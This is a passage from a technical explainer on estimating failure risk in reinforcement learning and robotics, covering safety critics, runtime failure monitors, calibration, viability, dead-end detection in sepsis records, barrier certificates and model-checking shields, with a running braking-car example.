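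Let I(s) be 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Let Q(s, a) now stand for the chance of failure, not the expected return, if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. If s is already unsafe, this chance is 1. If it isn't, any failure lies in the future, so the chance equals the average of Q(s′, a′) over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the policy takes there. In one line,

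Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · E[Q(s′, a′)]

The learning program doesn't know this average, but it observes single transitions. After each one, it computes a target y = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · Q(s′, a′) from its current estimates and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (y − Q(s, a))

The step size α lies between 0 and 1, so the new value is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1 and stays in that range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) makes this point for a critic that estimates the chance of staying safe. If the critic is a neural network, training instead reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y.

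Suppose all estimates for the braking car start at 0, except that Crashed is fixed at 1, and α is 0.5. The car goes from Near to Close and crashes. The estimate for Near does not change yet, because the estimate for Close was still 0 when the car got there, but the estimate for keeping speed in Close rises to 0.5. The next time the car slides from Near into Close, the target for Near is 0.5 and its estimate rises to 0.25. The effect of a crash thus reaches earlier states one step at a time. Later runs in which the car stops lower the estimate for Near again. With many runs and a shrinking step size, the estimates settle at 1 for Close and 0.1 for Near.

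### Why a critic's output may not be a probability

Srinivasan and colleagues multiply the average by a discount factor γ, which limits how far back the signal of a failure spreads. A failure k steps ahead is then weighted by γ^k. From Near, the braking car has a 0.1 chance of crashing in two steps, so with γ = 0.9 the critic's value is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. From Far, the crash is three steps away, so the value is 0.073, although the failure probability is still 0.1.

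Discounting greatly lowers the value given to distant failures. A crash that is certain to happen in 50 steps gets a value of 0.005, which is lower than the 0.009 for a 1% chance of crashing in the next step. The output therefore depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would happen. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their method keeps this discounted value, rather than the probability of failure itself, below a chosen threshold.

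Discounting makes the event that a critic predicts look less likely than it is. This is dangerous when the event is failure, and it makes the policy too cautious when the event is reaching a goal safely. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares discounted estimates of reaching the goal safely with the true probabilities and finds that an added compensation factor removes much of the excess caution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) avoids the problem by counting failures only within a fixed number of steps. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that learned value functions and barrier scores, which are other common safety scores from control theory, have no fixed relation to a probability.

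The estimate also depends on the policy used to train the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on a policy that the critic itself restricts. The program discards actions whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold and, if none remains, takes the least risky one. With this filter, the braking car would brake in Close, and the failure probability in Near would fall to 0.05. The critic's estimate for Near would approach 0.05, but without the filter the policy crashes from there twice as often.

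In their experiments, a simulated walking robot that was learning to go faster fell in about 5% of runs with the filter and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the agent took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05 and went straight between the pits when it was 0.2. The critic evidently ranks actions well enough to be useful, but neither result shows that an output of 0.2 means a 20% chance of failure.

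### Predicting how a run will end

Another approach is to classify a run in progress by whether it will end in failure. SMARLA, a monitor built by Zolfagharian and colleagues, uses the policy's Q-values, which are again in units of reward. It divides each action's Q-values into intervals of a fixed width and treats two states as the same abstract state if their Q-values for every action fall into the same intervals. In a highway driving task, this reduced 115,730 observed states to 136 abstract ones. SMARLA records which abstract states the run has visited as a list of zeros and ones. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then uses this list to estimate the probability of a safety violation.

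Because the forest learns from how runs ended, it can use Q-values even when they are wrong. If the braking car's network gave harmless-looking but distinctive values in Close, the forest could still learn that runs with those values end in a crash. It could not learn this if the values in Close matched those of a safe state, because the two would become one abstract state.

Zolfagharian and colleagues trained a monitor for each of three tasks, using 2,200 to 4,000 runs per task, of which 215 to 279 were unsafe. They then tested each monitor on 1,000 new runs. The monitors caught all 99 violations in Cart-Pole, where a cart balancing a pole must not leave its track, and all 132 in Mountain-Car, where a weak car must not roll over the left edge of a valley. In the highway task, the monitor caught 40 of 59 collisions.

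The forest also gives a confidence interval around its estimate, and the alarm can depend on the upper end of the interval, the estimate itself or the lower end. For each rule, the table lists the number of false alarms and the average number of steps left before the violation.

| Alarm when this reaches 50% | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 11 false, 104 steps | 2 false, 74 steps | 46 false, 3 steps |
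| Estimate | 2 false, 96 steps | 1 false, 63 steps | 40 false, 3 steps |
| Lower end of the interval | 0 false, 83 steps | 1 false, 51 steps | 38 false, 3 steps |

The results on the first two tasks look excellent, but the highway is the closest of the three to a real application. There, with the first rule, which Zolfagharian and colleagues recommend, the monitor missed a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. They report a recall of about 97% for the highway, but this is an average weighted by the number of safe and unsafe runs, and a monitor that never gave an alarm would reach 94%. The interval is also too narrow for a safety decision. It measures how much the trees' predictions differ, and adding trees narrows it without any new data.

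SMARLA needs recorded failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present a method called FIPER that learns only from successful runs, because making a real robot fail on purpose can be dangerous. It is designed for robots that imitate demonstrations and choose among several plausible movements at random. FIPER computes two scores and adds each up over the most recent steps:

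- Unfamiliarity of the observation. A network learns to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights, using only observations from successful runs. On familiar inputs the copy is good, and on unfamiliar ones the error grows.
- Uncertainty about the action. The program draws many action sequences from the policy and estimates their entropy. This is low if the sequences cluster around a few clear options, even very different ones such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and high if they form no clear groups.

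FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds, because robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes and sometimes hesitate in runs that succeed. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. On average, FIPER caught 91% of failures, and its alarms came after 30% of the maximum run length. It raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs. When either score alone could trigger an alarm, it caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. An older monitor, STAC, checks whether a robot's successive plans agree; Agia (2026) describes it in detail in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, STAC had a balanced accuracy (the average of the fractions of failed and successful runs classified correctly) of 0.68, compared with 0.78 for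 FIPER.

Because FIPER requires both scores to be high, it misses a mistake that the policy makes every time, no matter how unfamiliar the situation is. Criticality measures that sample a policy's own actions have the same limitation.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, November 2026) describes a predictor for requirements that depend on the order of events. In one task, a four-legged robot must repeatedly visit certain landmarks without touching a forbidden one. The robot's present position is not enough to tell whether it is on course, because that also depends on where it has already been. The predictor, a Mamba network suited to long sequences, therefore takes the whole run so far as input and estimates the probability that the robot will meet the specification at some later step. To create training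 data, the program cuts complete runs at random points and labels each first part according to what happened after the cut. The actor, which chooses the robot's actions, receives the predictor's internal features as an additional input.

On the robot task, this earned an average reward of 0.091, against 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that get the task's stages from an explicit diagram. A simple classifier could read the current stage from the predictor's internal state with 99.6% accuracy. Brozovich and colleagues used the predictor to train a better policy and do not report how well its probabilities match observed frequencies. The predictor also estimates the probability of success, and runs that only run out of time count as unsuccessful, so one minus that probability is not the probability of failure. The same training method would work equally well with the label "reached an unsafe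 state after the cut".

### Calibration, false alarms and missed failures

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often failure actually occurs, so that, for example, a fifth of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.2 end in failure. Engineers can check this by grouping states by predicted probability, running rollouts from each group and comparing the observed failure rates with the predictions. As with other rare events, a few thousand runs are too few to confirm a predicted probability of one in a million.

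Training on the outcomes of runs tends to produce calibrated values if the training data contain failures as often as they really occur. Developers often change that proportion so the network has enough failures to learn from. If they keep every failure but only a tenth of the safe cases, the estimate for a state with a true failure probability of 1% rises to about 9%. He et al. rebalance their data this way and state that their risk score ranks situations but is not a calibrated probability. A ranking is enough to decide what to test next, but an engineer who wants to compare a state's probability of failure with a risk threshold needs a calibrated estimate.

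A perfectly calibrated predictor can still fail to identify dangerous states. One in ten of the braking car's runs from Far ends in a crash, so a predictor that outputs 0.1 throughout every run is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate does not rise when the car reaches Close.

An alarm also needs a cut-off, and moving it trades false alarms against missed failures. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) shows that training to minimise the total number of errors can produce a predictor that never predicts a failure. This happens in an example where failures make up 12.5% of cases and the available observation is only loosely related to the outcome. More data do not help, because no other predictor would make fewer errors. Farid and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of the share of failures missed and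 the share of successes flagged, so that failures still count when they are rare.

When failures are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct ones. If a robot fails in one run out of 100 and a monitor has FIPER's average rates of correct and false alarms, 100 runs produce about one correct alarm and 35 false ones, and operators would soon start ignoring the alarms.

### What a guarantee on a predictor covers

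Several of these methods come with mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees cover different errors. FIPER uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the scores of past cases so that a new case of the same kind exceeds it with at most a chosen probability. Because the past cases are all successes, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, as Römer and colleagues state. The rates quoted above come from a threshold that varies over time. This threshold performed best in their tests, but the guarantee does not cover it.

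Farid and colleagues put an upper bound on both kinds of error. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory and is the error on the training data plus a term that shrinks as the number of training environments grows. They applied it to a drone that flies between obstacles and needs half a second to stop. In one setting, the bound on the total error rate was 12.8%, and the predictor was wrong in 10.1% of new simulated environments. When some obstacles were hidden behind others, the figures were 15.4% and 12.5%. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor caught all 11 impending crashes, though 11 crashes are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to 24%.

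The conformal guarantee holds on average over the data sets the engineers might have collected, so the predictor they actually have may do worse than the guarantee states. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for that predictor with a chosen high probability, such as 99%, but needs more data to be equally tight.

Both assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and both bound an average over cases, so neither gives the chance of failure from a particular state. For that, engineers need either rollouts from the state or an upper bound computed from an abstract model. They also have to repeat the analysis after retraining, since a new policy produces different runs.

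### From the danger of a state to overall risk

A failure probability describes how dangerous a state is once the policy is there. How much the state adds to overall risk also depends on how often the policy gets there. For the starting states of a run, He and colleagues write the overall risk as an average:

overall risk = Σ P(s) · p(s)

Here P(s) is the fraction of runs that start in state s, and p(s) is the probability of failure from s. If 90% of the braking car's runs start in Far, 9% in Near and 1% in Close, the overall probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109.

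This sum is valid because every run has exactly one starting state. Adding the chances of failure from every state that a run passes through, each weighted by the chance of reaching that state, would count the same crash several times. For example, a car that starts in Far always reaches Near and reaches Close one time in ten, so the sum would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, three times the true risk of 0.1.

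For a single state, one can multiply the chance of reaching it by the probability of failure from there. For Close, this gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is the entire risk of a run that starts in Far, so every crash in such a run passes through Close. If the policy learned to brake in Close, the product would fall to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Recording the two factors separately is useful because they change for different reasons. On a wet road, the car might slide from Near into Close three times in ten. The overall risk from Far would triple to 0.3, but the failure probability in Close would stay at 1, because the policy keeps its speed there on any road. Test drives on dry roads would give the correct failure probability in Close, but not how often the car gets there in the rain.

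## How much time is left before failure, and when is it too late?

A failure probability does not show when the failure would happen. The braking car is equally likely to crash from Far and from Near, but from Far it has one more step to prevent the crash, and braking there is certain to work.

### Three measures of the time left

Time to failure is the number of steps from a state until the policy first reaches an unsafe state. It usually varies from run to run. From the state Far, the policy crashes after 3 steps in one run out of ten and never crashes in the other nine.

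H-step viability is the probability that a given policy stays out of unsafe states for the next H steps, where H is the horizon. To calculate it, let F_H(s) be the chance of failure within H steps from state s. This is 1 if s is already unsafe. For any other state, F₀(s) = 0 and

F_H(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · F_{H−1}(s′)

where P(s′ | s) is the chance that the policy's action leads from s to s′. From Close, the braking car crashes within one step, so F₁(Close) = 1. This gives F₂(Near) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and F₃(Far) = 0.1. With one step less, F₁(Near) = 0.1 × F₀(Close) = 0, so F₂(Far) = 0. From Far, the failure probability is therefore 0 within two steps and 0.1 within three.

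Both measures assume that the same policy stays in control. Minimal risk instead assumes that the safest possible policy takes over. If the minimal risk is 1, the state is a dead end, because no policy can prevent the failure.

| State | Steps to the crash, if there is one | Survives 1 step | Survives 2 steps | Survives 3 steps | Never crashes under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
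| Near | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Close | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In Close it is too late for the learned policy but not for every policy, so the example has no dead ends.

The right horizon depends on how long the remedy takes to work. A monitor that looks one step ahead detects no risk until the car is in Close, where braking works only half the time. If it looks three steps ahead, it detects the risk in Far, where braking removes it completely. But the monitor then gives a warning at the start of every run, and nine in ten runs would have ended well anyway.

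Average time to failure is a poor substitute for these measures. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety filter, which corrects a policy's actions where necessary. The filter earns a reward of 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) for a failure, which ends the run. If the failure comes after T safe steps, the return is (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ). From the expected return Q they can therefore calculate a lower bound on the average number of safe steps:

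E[T] ≥ log_γ((1 − Q(1 − γ))/2)

For the braking car in Far, with γ = 0.9, the lower bound on the average time to failure is about 24 steps. The true average is infinite because most runs never crash. But every crash happens in the third step, so an engineer who took "at least 24 steps on average" as the time available to react would greatly overestimate it.

Eisele and colleagues also define viability without reference to a particular policy. A state is viable if at least one policy keeps the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. With T = 3 and δ = 0.1, Far and Near are viable and Close is not. No policy can bring the risk down to δ from a state that fails this test, but the state is not necessarily a dead end.

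### Continue, abort or fall

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, use H-step viability to protect humanoid robots that do flips. A flip takes one or two seconds, so a robot that goes off course has to react quickly. Their system, Viability-Aware Policy Selection (VAPS), can choose among three policies:

- The nominal policy performs the flip by following a recorded human movement.
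- The abort policy gives up the flip and tries to land on both feet.
- The protective-fall policy lets the robot fall but shields its head and hands, which are fragile and expensive.

For the nominal and the abort policy, a neural network estimates the viability

V(s) = Pr(Δ(s) > H)

where Δ(s) is the time to failure if that policy runs from state s. Failure here means that any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground. The protective fall is the last resort, so it needs no such estimate.

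Ju and colleagues generate the training data in simulation, where falls are harmless. They run each policy under random disturbances and record whether and when the robot falls. They then label each step 1 if the robot does not fall within the next H steps, and 0 otherwise. They chose H = 50, which is one second at 50 control steps per second. The network predicts the label from the last 20 observations, since a single observation does not fully describe the robot's state.

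The training runs have to start from states in which the policy would take over. An abort policy never takes over from a robot standing still, so its runs start mid-flip. Matching the starting states this way affected the switching decisions more than the network type, observation history length and choice of sensors combined.

The robot checks its estimates at every step and continues the flip as long as the nominal policy's estimated viability is above 0.2. Otherwise, it aborts if the abort policy's estimate is above 0.87 and goes into a protective fall if not. The robot continues the flip even when the abort policy has the higher estimate, for example 0.95 against 0.3. Once it leaves the flip, it cannot return, but it can still switch from an abort that is going wrong to a protective fall. Ju and colleagues chose the low threshold of 0.2 so that at most 1% of stable runs would trigger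 a false alarm.

On new simulated runs, the nominal policy's predictor detected 91.7% of falls, on average 0.42 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. Predictors modelled on an earlier system, SafeFall, learn from labels on the last part of each failed run. They detected 79% to 86% of falls, 0.21 to 0.32 seconds ahead. On a real robot, the VAPS predictor correctly classified all 13 side flips, of which eight succeeded and five failed. With no false alarms in only eight successes, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%.

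The next table compares four ways to respond to an alarm. The simulated robot attempted a front flip under disturbances strong enough to make it fall in more than a third of runs.

| Response to an alarm | Flip completed | Robot falls | Head hits the ground | Mean peak force on the head in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 955 N |
| Always abort | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 1,076 N |
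| Always use the protective fall | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 22 N |
| VAPS | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 29 N |

VAPS reduces completed flips by 2.5 percentage points and prevents most blows to the head. But the robot falls in only 7.4% of runs if it always aborts the flip, compared with 26.1% under VAPS. In about 19 runs out of 100, VAPS lets the robot fall although it could have landed on its feet, because the threshold of 0.87 requires near certainty. In return, the head hits the ground in 3.4 fewer runs out of 100, and much more gently. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad a fall is compared with a broken head.

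On the real robot, Ju and colleagues raised the first threshold to 0.3 to provoke more switches. In 15 of 18 trials, the policy that VAPS selected achieved its aim, such as landing upright after an abort. They also let VAPS supervise 16 versions of a flip policy saved at different stages of training. A new flip policy requires retraining only its own predictor, because the backup policies and the abort predictor do not depend on the flip policy.

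### Locating the point of no return

VAPS predicts a fall. Another method can find when a failing run became hopeless by retrying from earlier and earlier states in that run. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) applied this method to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. OpenVLA carried out ten simulated household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, and succeeded in 51.6% of 500 runs. A run counted as a failure if the robot had not finished the task after 520 steps, so a failure did not necessarily involve any harm.

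Rogers and colleagues define the recoverability of a state as the chance that the policy still succeeds from there. They estimate it by restoring the saved simulator state and letting the policy continue four times. In these continuations, the policy draws its actions at random from its own probabilities, because always taking the most probable action, as it did in the original runs, would reproduce the same failure every time. The point of no return is the earliest tested state after which the estimated recoverability never rises above 0.1 again, which with four continuations means that none of them succeeds.

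The test covered 838 states from 51 failed runs, with only four continuations from each state. If the true chance of recovery is 25%, all four continuations fail with probability 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, so almost a third of such states look hopeless. Concluding with 95% confidence that the chance of recovery is at most 0.1 would take 29 failures in a row. A state counts as too late only if all later tested states also look hopeless, which makes mistakes less likely early in a run. For example, three independently tested states with a 25% chance of recovery would all look hopeless only about 3% of the time. Towards the end of a run, there are few later tests to correct a mistake.

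Other errors remain no matter how many continuations are run. In one case, the robot was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but random actions occasionally shook it free, so the measured point of no return came too late. When the robot was carrying an object, random actions made it drop the object more often, so the measured point came too early. The time limit also distorts the result. Only 0.2% of continuations succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left, compared with about 20% with 200 steps left. When testing how well failures can be predicted before the point of no return, Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded cases where that point came after step 420.

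The predictor estimates the chance of failure from the model's internal activity over the last 40 steps. An alarm counts as actionable if it comes before the point of no return.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an actionable alarm | Median steps from alarm to point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

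None of these settings would satisfy an operator. At the strictest threshold, two thirds of failures get no warning while the policy can still recover. Sudden jumps in the predicted chance of failure are even less useful as warnings, because 83% of them came after estimated recoverability had fallen to 0.1 or less. Earlier studies measured warning time up to the end of the run, so they would have counted many of these late alarms as early ones.

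The point of no return is defined only for the policy under test. The braking car passes it on entering Close, where every continuation of the learned policy crashes. Engineers also have to restart from that state under other policies to find out whether any of them could still avoid the crash, as Ju and colleagues do with their abort policy.

### Dead ends in hospital records

Because doctors cannot return a patient to an earlier state and try another treatment, *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looks for dead ends in existing records. The records cover 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), 1,881 of whom died. Each step lasts four hours, and the possible actions are 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

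The method gives a reward r of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, without discounting. It then learns

Q_D(s, a) = E[r + max over a′ of Q_D(s′, a′)]

where the second term is 0 once the record has ended. Unlike a safety critic, this formula assumes the best possible treatment from then on. Fatemi and colleagues prove that −Q_D(s, a) is the minimum probability of death after treatment a, whatever doctors do later. For the braking car in Close, it is 0.5 for braking and 1 for keeping speed, so the smaller value is the minimal risk. In a dead end it is 1 for every action.

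From this they derive the rule that any treatment policy should choose a treatment with a probability of at most 1 + Q_D(s, a). If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time, a policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The rule works as a warning against bad treatments, but a policy cannot always satisfy it. In Close, it would allow the car to brake at most half the time and never to keep its speed, so the car would have no permitted action for the other half.

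With real data, the values are only estimates. One neural network learns Q_D and, as a check, a second learns the corresponding chance of recovery. The system raises a red flag if the median of Q_D over all 25 treatments is at most −0.25 and the median chance of recovery is at most 0.75. Fatemi and colleagues use the median instead of the best value because estimates for rarely used treatments can be far off. A red flag marks a state in which death is fairly likely after most treatments, which is a much weaker condition than being a dead end.

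In a test on 2,942 patients whose records were not used for training, the system flagged 2.7% of those who died as being in a dead end 48 hours before their records ended, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If these rates apply to all the test patients, the system made about eight correct flags and five false ones. Long-lasting flags were more informative, as 32.6% of the patients who died stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Fatemi and colleagues also compared the treatments that patients received around the time of their first flag with the five that the system rated safest. The treatments given had clearly worse estimated values, which the researchers take as a sign that better ones were available.

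*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents a later version of the method that estimates the whole distribution of outcomes and raises flags based on the average of the worst ones. Its warnings came 10 hours earlier on average, and detection rose by 20%. Some of this gain may only reflect a more sensitive alarm. Every patient's return is either −1 or 0, so with exact estimates the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is −10p, where p is the probability of death, or −1 once p reaches 0.1. Using this average then amounts to lowering the threshold for p.

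Both versions have a more serious problem, confounding, in which an unrecorded cause affects both the treatment and the outcome. This can happen because doctors did not choose the treatments at random. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival, and that half the patients are severely ill, with a 50% risk of death, and half are mildly ill, with a 10% risk. The records do not include severity, but the doctors can see it, and they give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The death rate is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% with the drug and 18% without it. A program trained on these records would wrongly estimate that the drug increases the risk of death, and more records of the same kind would only make that estimate look more certain.

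The sepsis data show the pattern expected from confounding. The estimated values fell 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased both fluids and vasopressors. The treatment may have harmed the patients, or the doctors may have been responding to a decline that the records captured only in part. Fatemi and colleagues argue that patients who died and patients who survived had similar estimated values and severity scores before that point, but this cannot rule out unrecorded differences. Killian and colleagues mention lifestyle and insurance status as factors that can influence treatment decisions. *medR* (2026) adds that chance makes deaths a noisy signal, since a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite the best care.

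A state can also look like a dead end because doctors treated it as one. In these records, "death" includes the moment when staff disconnect life support or a patient asks to stop treatment. If treatment is usually stopped in a certain condition, the data contain few recoveries from it, even if some patients could have recovered. The records can therefore support the claim that patients in a flagged state usually died under the care they received, but not that death was unavoidable. Fatemi and colleagues did not test their system on data from another hospital or ask clinicians to review its warnings, and they say that a red flag must not be read as a mathematical dead end.

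### Certified remaining horizons

When a system's equations are known, proofs can replace some of this guesswork. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a bound on the number of steps left until the system is permanently safe. Unlike with time to failure, a smaller number is better.

The method starts with a robust invariant set, a group of safe states that the system never leaves, whatever disturbance occurs. Next, a program looks for a barrier function h, which assigns a number to every state. It must be zero or negative outside the safe region, and until the system reaches the invariant set, each step must multiply h by at least a fixed factor g > 1. Outside the invariant set, h cannot exceed some maximum h_max, so this growth has to end soon. From a state x with h(x) > 0, the system reaches the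 invariant set within

K = ⌊log_g(h_max / h(x))⌋ + 1

steps, where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

Few systems satisfy the growth condition under every conceivable disturbance. Wu and colleagues therefore enforce it only for M sampled disturbances and prove that it then holds in any one step with probability at least 1 − ε. The system consequently reaches the invariant set, and stays safe forever, with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. This conclusion holds with confidence 1 − δ if

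M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in h. With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and 15 coefficients, 1,461 samples are enough.

Suppose g = 1.2, h_max = 1 and the system is in a state with h = 0.5. Then K = 4, and the probability of permanent safety is at least 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89. If h has risen to 0.8 two steps later, at most two steps remain and the bound improves to 0.97² ≈ 0.94. An operator could watch the certified horizon shrink in this way during a run. In one test system, the invariant set covers only 10% of the safe region, but the method certifies 87% of that region. The bound falls to 0.63 for states that may need 15 steps.

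The proof needs strong assumptions. The equations of motion must be continuous and known exactly. The disturbances must be independent of one another, follow the same distribution at every step and stay within known limits, and any disturbance within those limits must be possible. Under these assumptions, Wu and colleagues also prove that if the safe region contains no robust invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state. Eisele and colleagues allow disturbances of unlimited size, so they make no claims beyond a finite horizon.

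The nine test systems have at most six dimensions and no learned policy. To apply the method to a learned policy, engineers would have to include its neural network in the equations, but the computation requires polynomials, and most networks are not polynomials. A state without a certificate may still be safe, because the program may have failed to find a suitable function.

*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, for a fixed horizon in continuous time, a polynomial certificate always exists if the system meets the safety requirement with some margin, random noise acts in every direction, and the safe region has a regular boundary. Finding the polynomial for a large system is still an open problem. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses a different kind of certificate,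 which covers a learned controller up to horizon H if a deliberate overestimate of the set of states it can reach in H steps contains no unsafe state.

Exact barrier functions are hard to obtain for stochastic policies, so *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) estimates upper and lower bounds on them from sampled runs. Other researchers train a neural network as the barrier function, but it may satisfy the growth condition on the training data and violate it elsewhere. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks such a condition against the system's actual movements and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system, so operators should stop relying on its guarantee even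 if failure does not appear imminent.

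## Can a model of the environment sort all states by risk?

Rollouts and learned predictors cover only the states that someone tests or that appear in recorded runs. If engineers can write down every state, action and transition probability, as in the table for the braking car, a program can calculate the risk of all states at once. This is a form of model checking, which uses a mathematical model to compute whether a stated property holds, or with what probability.

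### Computing the risk of every action

The usual method is value iteration, which lengthens the horizon by one step at a time. Let R_h(s) be the minimal risk from state s within h steps. Like F_H(s), the learned policy's chance of failure within H steps, it is always 1 for an unsafe state and starts at 0 for every other state. For each further step, the program computes

R_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R_{h−1}(s′)

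R_h(s) = minₐ R_h(s, a)

The risk of an action is thus the average risk of the states it may lead to, and the risk of a state is the risk of its safest action. For the braking car, three passes are enough:

| Horizon | Far: brake | Far: keep speed | Near: brake | Near: keep speed | Close: brake | Close: keep speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
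| 3 steps | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A fourth pass would change nothing, so the last row also holds without any limit on the number of steps. Tools such as PRISM, Storm and Tempest do these calculations.

The results depend on the environment and not on the learned policy, so engineers can compute them before training and reuse them for every policy.

### Four categories of risk

Rieder and colleagues set a threshold ε for acceptable risk and compare every action with it. This sorts the states into four categories:

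- Safe: every action has a risk of at most ε.
- Critical: some actions have a risk of at most ε and others exceed it.
- Dangerous: no harm has happened yet, but every action has a risk above ε.
- Unsafe: the harm has already happened.

Crashed is unsafe at any threshold. The categories of the other states depend on how much risk people accept:

| Threshold ε | Far | Near | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
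| 0.01 | critical | dangerous | dangerous |
| 0.2 | safe | critical | dangerous |
| 0.5 | safe | safe | critical |

A list of critical states therefore means little without the threshold used to produce it. The list also depends on the horizon, because if the program computes only one step ahead, Near counts as safe at every threshold.

The categories can be used directly to build a shield, a component that blocks actions whose computed risk is too high. In safe states the shield permits every action, and in critical states it permits only those at or below the risk threshold. In dangerous states no action is that safe, so the shield of Rieder and colleagues permits only the least risky one. Other designs fall back on a fixed action such as braking or landing. The shield would make the car brake in Close with ε = 0.2, and as early as Far with ε = 0.01.

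The threshold limits the risk of a single decision, but the risk of a whole run can be much higher. Suppose a robot can, at every step, stop for good without risk or carry on with a 5% chance of an accident. Carrying on has a risk of 0.05, because the robot could stop immediately afterwards, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 always permits it. A robot that carries on 20 times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

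For the same reason, a policy can fail from a safe state. A car that never brakes will certainly crash from Far, yet Far is safe at ε = 0.2 because braking later would prevent nearly all of these crashes. The categories show where a wrong action would matter, but engineers have to query a particular policy to find out where it takes one.

### Querying the policy where its decisions matter

A large model has too many states to query one by one. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents importance-driven testing, which can often reach a verdict on every state after querying a small share of them.

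Their program keeps two estimates of the probability of staying safe from each state. The optimistic estimate assumes that the policy takes the best action in every state not yet queried, and the pessimistic estimate assumes that it takes the worst. If the pessimistic estimate meets the requirement, the policy meets it from that state, whatever it does in the unqueried states. If the optimistic estimate falls short, the policy fails the requirement from that state.

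To decide which states to query next, the program ranks them by

rank(s) = max over a, a′ of (e(s, a) − e(s, a′))

where e(s, a) is the optimistic estimate after action a. This is the best-minus-worst gap again, but it counts only safety and comes from the model, so a policy's mistaken Q-values cannot distort it. For the braking car, the ranks are 0.5 in Close, 0.45 in Near and 0.05 in Far.

The program queries the policy in the highest-ranked states and deletes from the model the actions the policy did not choose. It then recomputes both estimates and the ranks, and repeats until the estimates nearly agree or the testing budget runs out. Suppose the braking car must stay safe with probability at least 0.8 and the program queries one state at a time. The table gives the pessimistic and optimistic estimates for each state.

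| | Far | Near | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any query | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.5 |
| After querying Close (keeps speed) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 |
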